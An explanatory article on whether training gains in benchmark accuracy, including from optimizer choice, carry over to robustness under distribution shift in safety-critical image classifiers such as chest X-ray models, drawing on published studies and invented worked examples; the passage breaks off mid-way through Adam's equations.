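# Do training gains on benchmark accuracy carry over to robustness in safety-critical classifiers?

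## What does it mean for a training gain to carry over to robustness?

A deep classifier is a neural network of many layers that assigns an input, such as a photograph or an X-ray, to one or more of a fixed set of categories. Researchers usually justify a new training method by pointing to higher accuracy on a standard test set, or benchmark. Robustness is a separate property that describes how well the classifier works when its inputs differ from the data it learned from. It matters most in safety-critical uses, where an error can injure or kill someone.

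Suppose the developers of a chest X-ray classifier switch to a new optimizer, retrain the network, and see test accuracy rise from 90% to 92%. The classifier looks for pneumothorax (a lung that collapses when air leaks into the space around it) and several more common findings. The developers then call the new version safer. Accuracy gains like this are routinely reported. *Enhanced Chest Disease Classification Using an Improved CheXNet Framework* (2025), for example, reports better accuracy than CheXNet, a well-known 121-layer chest X-ray network, on a dataset that pools three public collections, and presents the improvement as relevant to clinical use. Such a gain is measured on one test set, but calling the classifier safer is a claim about patients whose X-rays are not in that set.

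### What a training procedure contains

Training starts from labelled examples, in this case X-rays whose correct findings are already recorded. The network uses millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn each image into a probability for each finding. A loss function compares those probabilities with the labels and returns a single number, which is higher when the match is worse. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, grows steeply when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The optimizer is the rule for using this gradient to adjust the weights at each step.

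The training procedure is everything that turns data and an architecture into a trained model, and the optimizer is only one part of it. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, describe a typical procedure. They trained a 121-layer network on X-rays from Stanford with cross-entropy and the optimizer Adam, using a learning rate (the basic step size) of 0.0001 and batches of 16 images. They lowered the learning rate when progress stalled and stopped after at most 30 passes through the data. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, used a different optimizer, SGD with momentum, on a similar task, but they also used a learning rate ten times as high, batches of 8 and up to 50 passes. If one team's classifiers had performed better on new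 data than the other's, we couldn't have told whether the optimizer was the reason. We would have the same problem with the makers in the opening case if they also retuned the learning rate.

Developers divide their data into a training set for the optimizer, a validation set for choosing settings and deciding when to stop, and a test set that stays untouched until the end. Rafferty and Rajan divided theirs 80/10/10 by patient, so that no person's films appeared in more than one part and a network could not score well by recognising individuals. The parts still share other things, such as the scanners, the habits of the staff and the mix of patients. Accuracy on a test set from the same source as the training data is called in-distribution accuracy, and benchmark accuracy is usually of this kind.

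### How data can shift

A distribution shift is any systematic difference between a model's training data and the data on which it is tested or used. Shifted accuracy is the model's accuracy under such a shift. Definitions of robustness often cover a narrower range of shifts. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) defines robustness as the ability to keep predictions accurate under perturbations, which describes blurred films better than images from a new hospital.

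A new hospital is the simplest kind of shift, in which the data come from a site or camera that contributed nothing to training. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets with shifts like those that arise in real use. In one, a classifier must find tumour tissue in slides from five hospitals. Accuracy was 93.2% on new slides from the training hospitals and 70.3% at a hospital held out of training. Across repeated runs of the same procedure, accuracy at the held-out hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, three times the gain in the chest X-ray example. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a similar testbed of seven image datasets, each drawn from several sources such as photographs and sketches.

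Even a careful attempt to collect the same data again can produce a shift. ImageNet is the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-V2, a new test set of 10,000 photographs, by following the original collection process as closely as they could. Classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on the original test set.

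Sometimes the training data includes every group of cases and only the proportions change in use, as when a classifier moves to a clinic whose patients are much older. Researchers often test for this by measuring the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. In a WILDS dataset of online comments, a classifier for abusive language was 92.2% accurate on average but 56.0% accurate on its worst demographic group.

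A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. The best-known medical example comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), in which a radiologist reviewed a chest X-ray classifier's errors on pneumothorax. Many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, although 80% of the pneumothorax films in the test set showed one. The classifier therefore did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the reading. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random film with the condition above a random film without it. The classifier's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

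That result is from 2019, but the shortcut persists in newer models. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested models that learn from images and text together, and all but one did better on films with drains. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller difference in one such model, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, though its probabilities were overconfident. Their comparison is slightly unreliable, because when they visually inspected five films without pneumothorax, three labelled "no drain" showed a drain.

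Corruption means degraded inputs, such as a film blurred because the patient moved. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. Corruption robustness is a classifier's average performance on damage chosen without regard to that classifier. Adversarial robustness is its performance in the worst case, when an attacker searches, within a set limit, for the change to the image that makes it fail. Adversarial training is training on inputs that such an attack has altered. The limit usually caps how much the pixels can change, but *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) argues for attacks that also produce clinically plausible films.

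These kinds of robustness often don't occur together. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 versions of one network that differed only in training, and found that accuracy under adversarial attack did not correlate with accuracy on most other tests. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to artificial changes such as added noise often gave little or no help on natural shifts such as ImageNet-V2. A claim that an optimizer "improves robustness" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the shift.

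### Three claims about a gain

Even if the makers of the chest X-ray classifier name a shift and test both versions at a second hospital, they might mean three different things by saying that the gain carries over.

People who say a training gain carries over to robustness might mean that accuracy on shifted data rises, so that the classifier reads more films correctly at a second hospital. They might mean that the gap between in-distribution and shifted accuracy shrinks, so that the benchmark figure overstates shifted accuracy by less. Or they might mean that shifted accuracy rises by more than the benchmark gain predicts. This last claim needs a baseline, usually a trend line fitted to the two accuracies across many ordinarily trained models. A model's effective robustness is its shifted accuracy minus the shifted accuracy that the trend line predicts.

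The figures below are invented. They assume a trend line where each extra point of benchmark accuracy goes with 1.5 extra points of accuracy at the second hospital.

| Training procedure | Benchmark accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Trend-line prediction (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old procedure | 90 | 78 | 12 | 78 | 0 |
| Optimizer A | 92 | 79 | 13 | 81 | −2 |
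| Optimizer B | 92 | 81 | 11 | 81 | 0 |
| Procedure C | 88 | 77 | 11 | 75 | +2 |

Optimizer A improves accuracy at the second hospital, but the gap between accuracy there and on the benchmark has grown. An ordinary model with 92% on the benchmark would have reached 81% at the second hospital. A's model falls short of that, so less of its benchmark gain carried over than usual.

Optimizer B narrows the gap only by moving up the trend line. Moving up the line narrows the gap whenever the slope is greater than one, as it can be on real data. Recht and colleagues measured a slope of about 1.1 for ImageNet-V2 and 1.7 for a similar remake of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images. AlexNet, an early deep network, lost 12.5 points on ImageNet-V2 and the most accurate model they tested lost 10.7, yet both lie close to the same line. Procedure C narrows the gap and beats the trend line, but it is less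 accurate than the old procedure at both hospitals. For this reason, Taori and colleagues ask that a useful change raise accuracy on the shifted data as well as effective robustness.

Optimizer A has a real counterpart in network design. The error rate on clean ImageNet photographs fell from 43.5% with AlexNet to 23.9% with the later ResNet-50. Hendrycks and Dietterich scored errors on corrupted photographs on a scale where AlexNet is 100, and ResNet-50 scored 76.7, a large improvement. When they counted only the extra errors that corruption caused, ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. This comparison is between architectures, but the arithmetic is the same for an optimizer.

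Even when the gap is the right quantity to measure, it can mislead because, as Koh and colleagues point out, the shifted test set may simply be harder. Wheat heads, for example, are harder to pick out where the crop grows more densely, so even a detector trained on images from that region would struggle. ImageNet-V2 is easier to interpret because people do about equally well on it and the original ImageNet. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) concludes from this that a model scoring 75% on ImageNet should ideally score 75% on ImageNet-V2 too, whereas most ImageNet models of the time dropped by about 12 points.

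Taori and colleagues describe two hypothetical models, one whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a distribution shift and one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%, and they call the first more robust. A hospital whose data resembles the shifted data should still buy the second, other things being equal, because it makes fewer mistakes there. Someone choosing a finished classifier needs to know its accuracy on the shifted data. Effective robustness is useful to researchers because it measures whether a new training procedure improves that accuracy by more than an ordinary gain in accuracy would. "Our optimizer makes classifiers more robust" is a claim about effective robustness, so a rise in shifted accuracy alone doesn't establish it.

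### What an average leaves out

All three claims concern average accuracy, which counts every error the same. Suppose 20 of 1,000 chest X-rays show a pneumothorax. The old classifier misses 4 of the 20 and raises 96 false alarms, which makes 100 errors and 90% accuracy. The new one misses 10 and raises 70 false alarms, which makes 80 errors and 92% accuracy. Accuracy has risen by two points, but the number of missed pneumothoraces has more than doubled. The two kinds of error are far from equally harmful. Rafferty and Rajan note that in pneumonia, a missed case may delay life-saving treatment, while a false alarm may mean unnecessary antibiotics.

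Overall accuracy can improve with training while detection of a particular diagnosis gets worse. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tests vision–language models on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One of them, HuatuoGPT-Vision, is the general model Qwen2.5-VL with further training on medical material, so comparing the two shows the effect of a training change on a fixed architecture. Overall accuracy rose from 51.8% to 53.4%, but the share of enlarged hearts detected fell from 29% to 12%. Neither model detected any of the 432 pneumothoraces. Both overall scores are barely better than guessing, so nobody should have trusted either model, but those scores didn't show which diagnosis had got worse.

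Among the better models in the same study, MedGemma had the highest overall accuracy, 69.8%, against 62.0% for Lingshu. On a separate set of films in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, MedGemma caught 47% of the pneumothoraces and Lingshu caught 86%. But Lingshu raised false alarms on 25% of the healthy films, against 5% for MedGemma. Choosing between them means deciding how many false alarms to accept for each additional pneumothorax caught, and overall accuracy does not help with that decision.

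Breaking the results down by diagnosis helps, but performance can still vary within a diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a hip-fracture classifier with an AUC of 0.994. It caught 98% of fractures overall but 90% of the subtle ones, which doctors are most likely to want help with. Halimi and colleagues grouped films from hospitals outside the training data by their balance of coarse and fine detail, without using any labels. The AUC was often markedly lower on films with an unusual balance, though in a few cases it was higher, and neither visible differences nor patient demographics readily explained why. A developer could miss such groups even after checking every diagnosis, age band and sex.

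## Do classifiers that score higher on a benchmark also do better on shifted data?

Classifiers that score higher on a benchmark usually do better on shifted data too. When researchers plot many classifiers' benchmark accuracy against their accuracy on shifted data, the points often lie close to a single rising line. This pattern, known as accuracy on the line, is the best reason to expect a training gain to carry over, and the line is the baseline for measuring effective robustness. But the pattern fails on some shifts, including one between hospitals, and on some real datasets the more accurate classifiers do worse after the shift.

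### The evidence for a line

By 2019, researchers had been comparing ImageNet models on the same test images for almost ten years. Some of the reported progress might have come from tuning models to those images, in which case recent models would have improved little on new photographs. Recht and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-V2, to test this. They collected candidate photographs from Flickr, which the makers of ImageNet had also used, and paid crowd workers to select those that showed a given class. They then sampled the test set so that workers selected its images about as often as they selected the original ones.

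More than 60 classifiers ranked in almost the same order on the new images as on the original ones. The first-place model fell to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images. Recent models had improved at least as much on the new images as on the original ones. Tuning to the original test set could therefore explain the drop in accuracy only if it had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

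The size of the drop depended on how the researchers chose the images. Recht and colleagues also built a test set from the photographs in the same pool that workers picked most often. Average accuracy on this set was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set, whereas on the matched set it was 11.8 points lower. In both cases, a straight line fitted the relation between the models' original and new accuracy well. The models' relative performance was therefore much more stable than the average change in accuracy, which differed by about 14 points between the two sets even though both contained correctly labelled images from one source.

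Taori and colleagues looked for the same pattern on other natural shifts. They ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and, for each shift, fitted a line to the 78 models with ordinary training. R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for (1 is a perfect fit), was 1.00 for ImageNet-V2, 0.95 for ObjectNet (photographs of objects in varied scenes), and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames. Another 86 models had been designed to be more robust, for example by adversarial training, but few of them rose clearly above these lines. The main exceptions were models trained on far more data, though some of those did not rise clearly above the lines either.

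The largest of the three studies, *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), gave the pattern its name. Miller, Taori and colleagues evaluated more than 3,000 models, from deep networks to much older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding similar training images. For each shift, they trained many models on one dataset, tested each on data from the same source and on shifted data, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. Some of their results are below.

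| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another image source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
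| Wildlife photographs, after pre-training on ImageNet | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, no pre-training | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

The last row is weak evidence of a linear relation, since a line leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained. The two wildlife rows follow different lines, so pre-training can change how benchmark performance relates to performance on shifted data.

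Miller and colleagues deliberately varied how they trained their models, which is the most relevant experiment for anyone proposing a new optimizer. They changed the optimization algorithm and its settings, the model's size and the strength of regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. They also tested networks after every pass through the data and trained others on as little as 1% of it. All these changes moved models along the line relating CIFAR-10 accuracy to CIFAR-10.2 accuracy, and hardly any model left it (R² = 0.99). Four other shifts gave similar results. On these shifts, a better optimizer improved shifted accuracy in the same way as more data or longer training did.

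### The probit scale and effective robustness

The relationship between accuracy on the original test and accuracy on the new one can't be a straight line over the whole range when both are plotted as ordinary percentages. If extended downwards, the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10 would predict a score of zero on the new test for a model with 43% on the original, but random guessing among the ten classes would score 10%.

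Researchers avoid this by rescaling the axes. The probit of an accuracy is the point with that share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) to its left. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% has a probit of 1 and 97.7% has a probit of 2. A gain of one percentage point therefore raises the probit more as accuracy nears 100%. This makes sense because a rise from 97% to 98% removes a third of the remaining errors. Recht and colleagues and Miller and colleagues both got closer fits with probits than with percentages. Taori and colleagues used the logit, a similar transformation.

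Suppose that ordinary models for some task follow this invented line:

probit(shifted accuracy) = 0.9 × probit(in-distribution accuracy) − 0.3

The probit of 76% is 0.7063. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.3 gives 0.3357, and 63.1% of the area under the standard normal curve lies to the left of that point. A model with 76% on the benchmark should score about 63.1% on the shifted data. The same steps give 65.4% for a model with 78%, so a two-point gain on the benchmark predicts a gain of a little over two points on the shifted data. On the same line, a rise from 90% to 92% predicts a rise from 80.3% to 83.3%.

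Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁(f) is the in-distribution accuracy of model f, acc₂(f) is its shifted accuracy, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with in-distribution accuracy x. Suppose one new training method scores 78% and 65.4%. Its effective robustness is zero, even though it beats the old model on both tests. A method that scores 78% and 68% has an effective robustness of about 2.6 points.

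Miller and colleagues describe a trick that raises effective robustness while making a classifier worse. If the task has 1,000 classes and half of the answers from the 78% model on the invented line are replaced with classes picked at random, the model's accuracy falls to about 39% on the benchmark and 32.7% on the shifted data. The line predicts only 29.1% on the shifted data for a model with 39% on the benchmark, so the degraded classifier has an effective robustness of 3.6 points, more than the method that scored 68%.

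Taori and colleagues guard against this with relative robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted data after a given change to its training, minus the accuracy of the same model without that change. Relative robustness can be negative even when effective robustness is positive. On a test that takes a classifier's worst answer across neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. Ordinary training would therefore have produced a more accurate ResNet-50 on the shifted data, on average.

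### Why a line might arise

It isn't obvious that models as different as nearest neighbours and deep networks should share a line. Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model of how this could happen, which they offer as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Every image has a difficulty τ and every classifier has a skill s. The classifier labels the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the reverse of the probit and turns a point on the bell curve back into a share. If the difficulties in a test set themselves follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then averaging over the images gives

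probit(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

This is a linear function of skill, s, for both the original test set (μ₁, σ₁) and the shifted one (μ₂, σ₂). Eliminating s gives a linear relation between the two probits, with slope √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and intercept (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1). The invented line above would arise if difficulty had a standard deviation of 1 in the original images and 1.21 in the shifted ones, and the shifted images were harder by 0.47 on average.

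The important assumption is that one number, skill, describes each classifier. A new optimizer that only raises skill will move a model along the line relating benchmark accuracy to accuracy on shifted data. An optimizer would move the model off that line only if it changed which images are hard, perhaps by producing a network that relies less on the background.

Miller and colleagues prove that a line arises in a different setting. The inputs are points in a space of d dimensions, and the two classes form round clouds centred on μ and −μ, with a spread of σ in every direction. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α, moves the centres by β in a random direction, and multiplies the spread by γ. The classifiers are linear, which means that each divides the space with a flat boundary. If a classifier's makers knew nothing of the random direction, then with probability at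 least 1 − δ,

|probit(acc₂) − (α/γ) × probit(acc₁)| ≤ (β/γσ) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

The two probits therefore lie near a line with slope α/γ, and the possible deviation from that line shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly parallel to any boundary chosen beforehand, so a shift in that direction moves few points across it. With β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1, there is a 95% probability that the deviation is at most 0.14 in 100 dimensions, and at most 0.004 in 100,000.

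The theorem also suggests three cases where a line should fail. An attacker who knows the classifier can choose the direction that hurts it most, which is why adversarial accuracy doesn't follow the line. Pre-training data may contain information about the direction of the shift. The clouds may also change shape as well as size. Miller and colleagues tested this last case on CIFAR-10. R² was only 0.44 when they added noise that was equally strong in every direction, which changes the shape of the data, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images. That is good evidence for the explanation in one case, though photographs are far from round clouds and most of the classifiers in the study weren't linear.

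### Shifts without a line

Miller and colleagues studied only one medical shift, and they found no usable linear relationship there between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data. In Camelyon17, the WILDS dataset of tissue slides, models with 95% accuracy on new slides from the training hospitals scored from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% at a hospital left out of training. The variation persisted when the researchers averaged ten training runs for each model. Strong data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, reduced the variation but did not remove it.

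The relationship between standard and shifted accuracy can also become nonlinear when test images are selected based on how an existing model classifies them. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A, a rise that a line fitted to the weaker models would not have predicted.

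In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues examined how common such exceptions are. They combined 36 datasets into 172 pairs, each with one dataset for training and another for the shifted test, and fine-tuned more than 31,000 ImageNet-pretrained networks of nine architectures. On some pairs, accuracy on the shifted data rose along a clear line with in-distribution accuracy. On others, models with nearly identical in-distribution accuracy differed widely on the shifted data. In a third group every model did badly after the shift, and in a fourth the two accuracies showed no clear relationship.

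Even so, Wenzel and colleagues recommend maximising in-distribution accuracy. They never saw accuracy on shifted data tend to fall as in-distribution accuracy rose, and among the measures they could compute from in-distribution data alone, ordinary classification error best predicted error after a shift. Accuracy on other shifted datasets predicted it even better. Their advice is reasonable for someone who has no shifted data, but their results don't show how optimizers compare, because they fine-tuned every network with Adam.

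### When higher accuracy goes with worse results

A classifier can score higher on a benchmark and do worse on shifted data. For example, if pneumothorax films usually show a chest drain at one hospital and usually don't at another, a classifier that relies more on the drain will gain accuracy at the first hospital and lose it at the second. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) prove a simple version of this for linear regression. Adding a spurious feature to the model lowers its error on the original data and raises its error on the shifted data if the feature's relation to the label changes enough between the two.

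They then looked for the effect in Camelyon17. They took ten networks that others had trained on the dataset with different seeds, froze all but the last layer of each, and retrained that layer with ten new seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Among the classifiers built from the same network, in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on shifted data moved in opposite directions as the number of passes changed, though in-distribution accuracy varied only slightly. This held for nearly all ten networks.

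To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues trained 24 last layers at a time with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. Among these classifiers, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with in-distribution accuracy and then fell, so the classifier with the highest benchmark score was not the best one for the new hospital.

Earlier studies could easily have missed this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers with ten passes of ordinary retraining and plotted all ten groups together, the falling trends disappeared and the plot showed the same vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported for Camelyon17. Selecting models by in-distribution accuracy before plotting them has a similar effect, because it discards the models that would reveal a trade-off. Naganuma and colleagues later studied optimizers across a wider range of settings and also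 found more varied relations than a single line.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes one way the relation can reverse, which depends on wrong labels in the training data. A network with enough weights can reach 100% accuracy on its training set even when some labels are wrong. It can't fit the wrong labels using the features that determine the class, so it uses nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. This may do little harm on new data from the same source, but if a shift changes the nuisance features, the network's answers change too.

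Their theorem concerns a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and decides by whether the total is positive. It assumes that some set of signal features could separate the classes perfectly and that the shift leaves those features alone. Three further conditions then guarantee many errors. The classifier must give appreciable weight to the nuisance features it uses, with each weight between τ and M in size. The shift must tend to move those features against the classifier, by a weighted average of at least γ. And the classifier's correct decisions must be narrow ones, with no positive total above τγk, where k is the number of nuisance features in use. The probability that the shift overturns a correct positive decision is then at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

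Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

Here C is the largest positive total and σ measures the random spread of the shift. Suppose that all the nuisance weights are the same size, C is half its permitted maximum, γ is 0.2 and σ is 1. The shift then overturns at least 39% of the correct positive decisions with 100 nuisance features, and at least 99% with 1,000. An extension of the theorem loosens the conditions by allowing some decisions to have wide margins, and still gives a lower bound on the errors.

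More training data doesn't necessarily make a classifier more robust to shift. In a simulation with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% of labels wrong, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted data. A larger set contains more wrong labels to fit, so the classifier used more nuisance features and gave them more weight.

Sanyal and colleagues saw the same reversal in satellite images. They trained more than 400 networks on a version of the data in which the region was spuriously correlated with the label. With correct labels, in-distribution and shifted accuracy rose together. When the researchers corrupted labels with a probability of one half and trained until the networks fitted every label, the relation turned negative. It stayed positive, though weaker, among networks that didn't fit all the corrupted labels because of early stopping,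 stronger regularisation or a smaller size. Whether accuracy carried over therefore depended partly on the training procedure. Training to zero error on badly labelled data could plausibly reduce accuracy on shifted data in a way that a benchmark with the same kinds of images as the training set wouldn't reveal.

### Are these cases rare or artificial?

The objection has some merit. Nobody would knowingly train a safety-critical classifier on labels corrupted at that rate. The clearest pattern in Camelyon17 comes from last layers trained with an unusual penalty. Wenzel and colleagues saw no falling trend in any of their 172 pairs.

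Teney and colleagues reply that most studies were poorly suited to detecting an inverse relation, and their reconstruction of the vertical line supports this. They also tested five more datasets with standard networks and well-known training methods, without the penalty, and found inverse relations to some extent in four. In one of these, where models sort research papers by subject, the epoch with the best in-distribution accuracy was often a poor choice for the shifted data. The same was true of Waterbirds, though that dataset is artificial, since its makers pasted birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Teney and colleagues also point to falling trends in other researchers' published results, including those for CIFAR-10 models on a subset of test images.

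This counters the claim that inverse relations occur only in contrived experiments. It doesn't show that they are common, and Teney and colleagues accept that their frequency is hard to estimate. They suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. When the new data comes from a repeat of the original collection process, as with ImageNet-V2, models that score higher on the benchmark also score higher on the new data. Larger shifts make more features misleading, so the relation may weaken or reverse, and under an extreme shift every model fails. This ordering is informal, and a developer can't use it to predict which pattern a particular hospital's data will produce.

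### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has raised a different problem: a rise in overall accuracy on shifted data can be misleading. Suppose a classifier with a higher benchmark score than another is 10 points more accurate on 400 of the 1,000 patients at a second hospital and 3 points less accurate on the other 600. It gets 40 more patients right in the first group and 18 fewer in the second, so its overall accuracy is 2.2 points higher. A plot of overall accuracy would show that the benchmark gain carried over, even though the classifier did worse on the group that includes most of the patients.

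Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found this kind of pattern in real benchmarks (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, 2025). Their method, OODSelect, searches the shifted test data for subsets where the usual relation does not hold. MIT EECS reports in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second hospital. A search for failures will find some small subset in almost any dataset, so the existence of such subsets proves little. A subset of up to 75% of patients is harder to dismiss, and the researchers also report that the images in their subsets share recognisable features.

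The choice of benchmarks may also make the line look more general than it is. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that popular benchmarks show a rising line because they leave out the shifts in which spurious correlations do harm. If so, a strong line is a reason to doubt that a benchmark tests for shortcuts such as the chest drain. Salaudeen told Stanford HAI, in *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, that researchers tend to assume standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use, and that some critical applications need more protection from spurious correlations.

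Other medical results show that benchmark accuracy overstates performance elsewhere, but they provide less evidence about how models compare with one another. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) compares ten published models on seven public benchmarks and five collections from hospitals in China, Japan and Germany. For most models, specificity (the share of films without the abnormality that a model correctly clears) was lower on the hospital collections, by 0.15 for one model and 0.09 for another. Ten models are too few to establish a trend line, but unequal losses like these can change which model is the better choice.

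Rafferty and Rajan found that every architecture they tried did well on its own dataset and poorly on others. They conclude that the datasets matter more than the network design, which fits the finding that architectures tend to fall on the same line. They also found that AUC held up better than measures that depend on a fixed decision threshold. At new sites, the models typically still caught most of the disease but raised more false alarms. A line drawn through AUC values could therefore hide a serious problem at a hospital using the original threshold.

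In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that pre-training data determined how a large language model's loss on one body of text related to its loss on another or on a later task. Optimization settings, model size and even large changes of architecture generally had little effect. These results are about loss in language models, so they don't show that the same holds for image classifiers, but they agree with what Miller and colleagues found when they varied the optimizer.

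A safe system may also need to recognise inputs that belong to none of its classes, and higher accuracy seems to help with this only up to a point. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares this ability across training methods. Among models with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level of a standard ResNet-50, more accurate models tended to be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, with a rank correlation of 0.38 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Above that level, the correlation was −0.08, which is close to none.

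### What the line permits one to infer about a new training procedure

Suppose a team has a new optimizer that raises benchmark accuracy from 76% to 78%, and earlier models for the same task follow the invented line closely. If the team has kept the training data the same, it can reasonably expect shifted accuracy to rise from about 63% to about 65%. Miller and colleagues' experiments support that expectation, since changing the optimizer moved their models along the line. The gain would be useful, and the team could say that the new classifier should make fewer errors under that shift. But it couldn't say that the optimizer improves robustness in any further sense, because it would expect the same gain from any other method that reached 78%.

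To claim more, the team has to measure both accuracies and show that the new model lies further above the line than chance would explain. Miller and colleagues recommend plotting the new model alongside existing ones. Even when R² is high, the scatter around the line can be large compared with the gain from an optimizer. If the probits of the models' shifted accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.4, an R² of 0.996 still leaves a typical deviation of about 0.9 percentage points for a model near 70%. The test set adds uncertainty, which Recht and colleagues put at up to one point either way for 10,000 images. An effective robustness of 2.6 points would be distinguishable from this variation, but half a point would not.

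The expectation also applies only to average accuracy, and only to the shift for which the team has a line. Miller and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect a line on similar shifts, but its slope and height may differ, and Camelyon17 shows that data from a new hospital may not produce a line at all. The team also can't assume that a new training procedure will behave like the older ones that define the line. If the new procedure trains the model for longer or fits wrong labels more completely, the model may have passed the point where further benchmark gains help on shifted data. Saving the model at several stages of training and testing each version on shifted data would reveal such a decline, but testing only the version with the best benchmark score could miss it.

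## Does the choice between SGD and Adam affect robustness?

The choice can matter, but neither optimizer produces more robust networks in general. Networks trained with SGD have usually kept more of their accuracy under noise and on many natural distribution shifts, while networks trained with Adam have done better on some data with spurious correlations. Miller and colleagues saw neither effect on CIFAR-10, where changing the optimizer only moved models along the trend line relating accuracy on the original distribution to accuracy under shift. Both effects probably come from the way Adam scales the step for each weight.

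### How SGD and Adam update a weight

Let θ be one weight, g the gradient of the loss for that weight on the current batch of examples, and η the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weight against its gradient:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − ηgₜ

SGD with momentum adds a fading memory of earlier steps, where γ (often 0.9) sets how slowly the memory fades:

vₜ = γvₜ₋₁ + ηgₜ

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − vₜ

Momentum smooths out differences between batches and speeds up movement in a consistent direction. A variant called Nesterov momentum measures the gradient at the point where momentum is about to carry the weights.

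Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

sₜ = β₂sₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η m̂ₜ / (√ŝₜ + ε)

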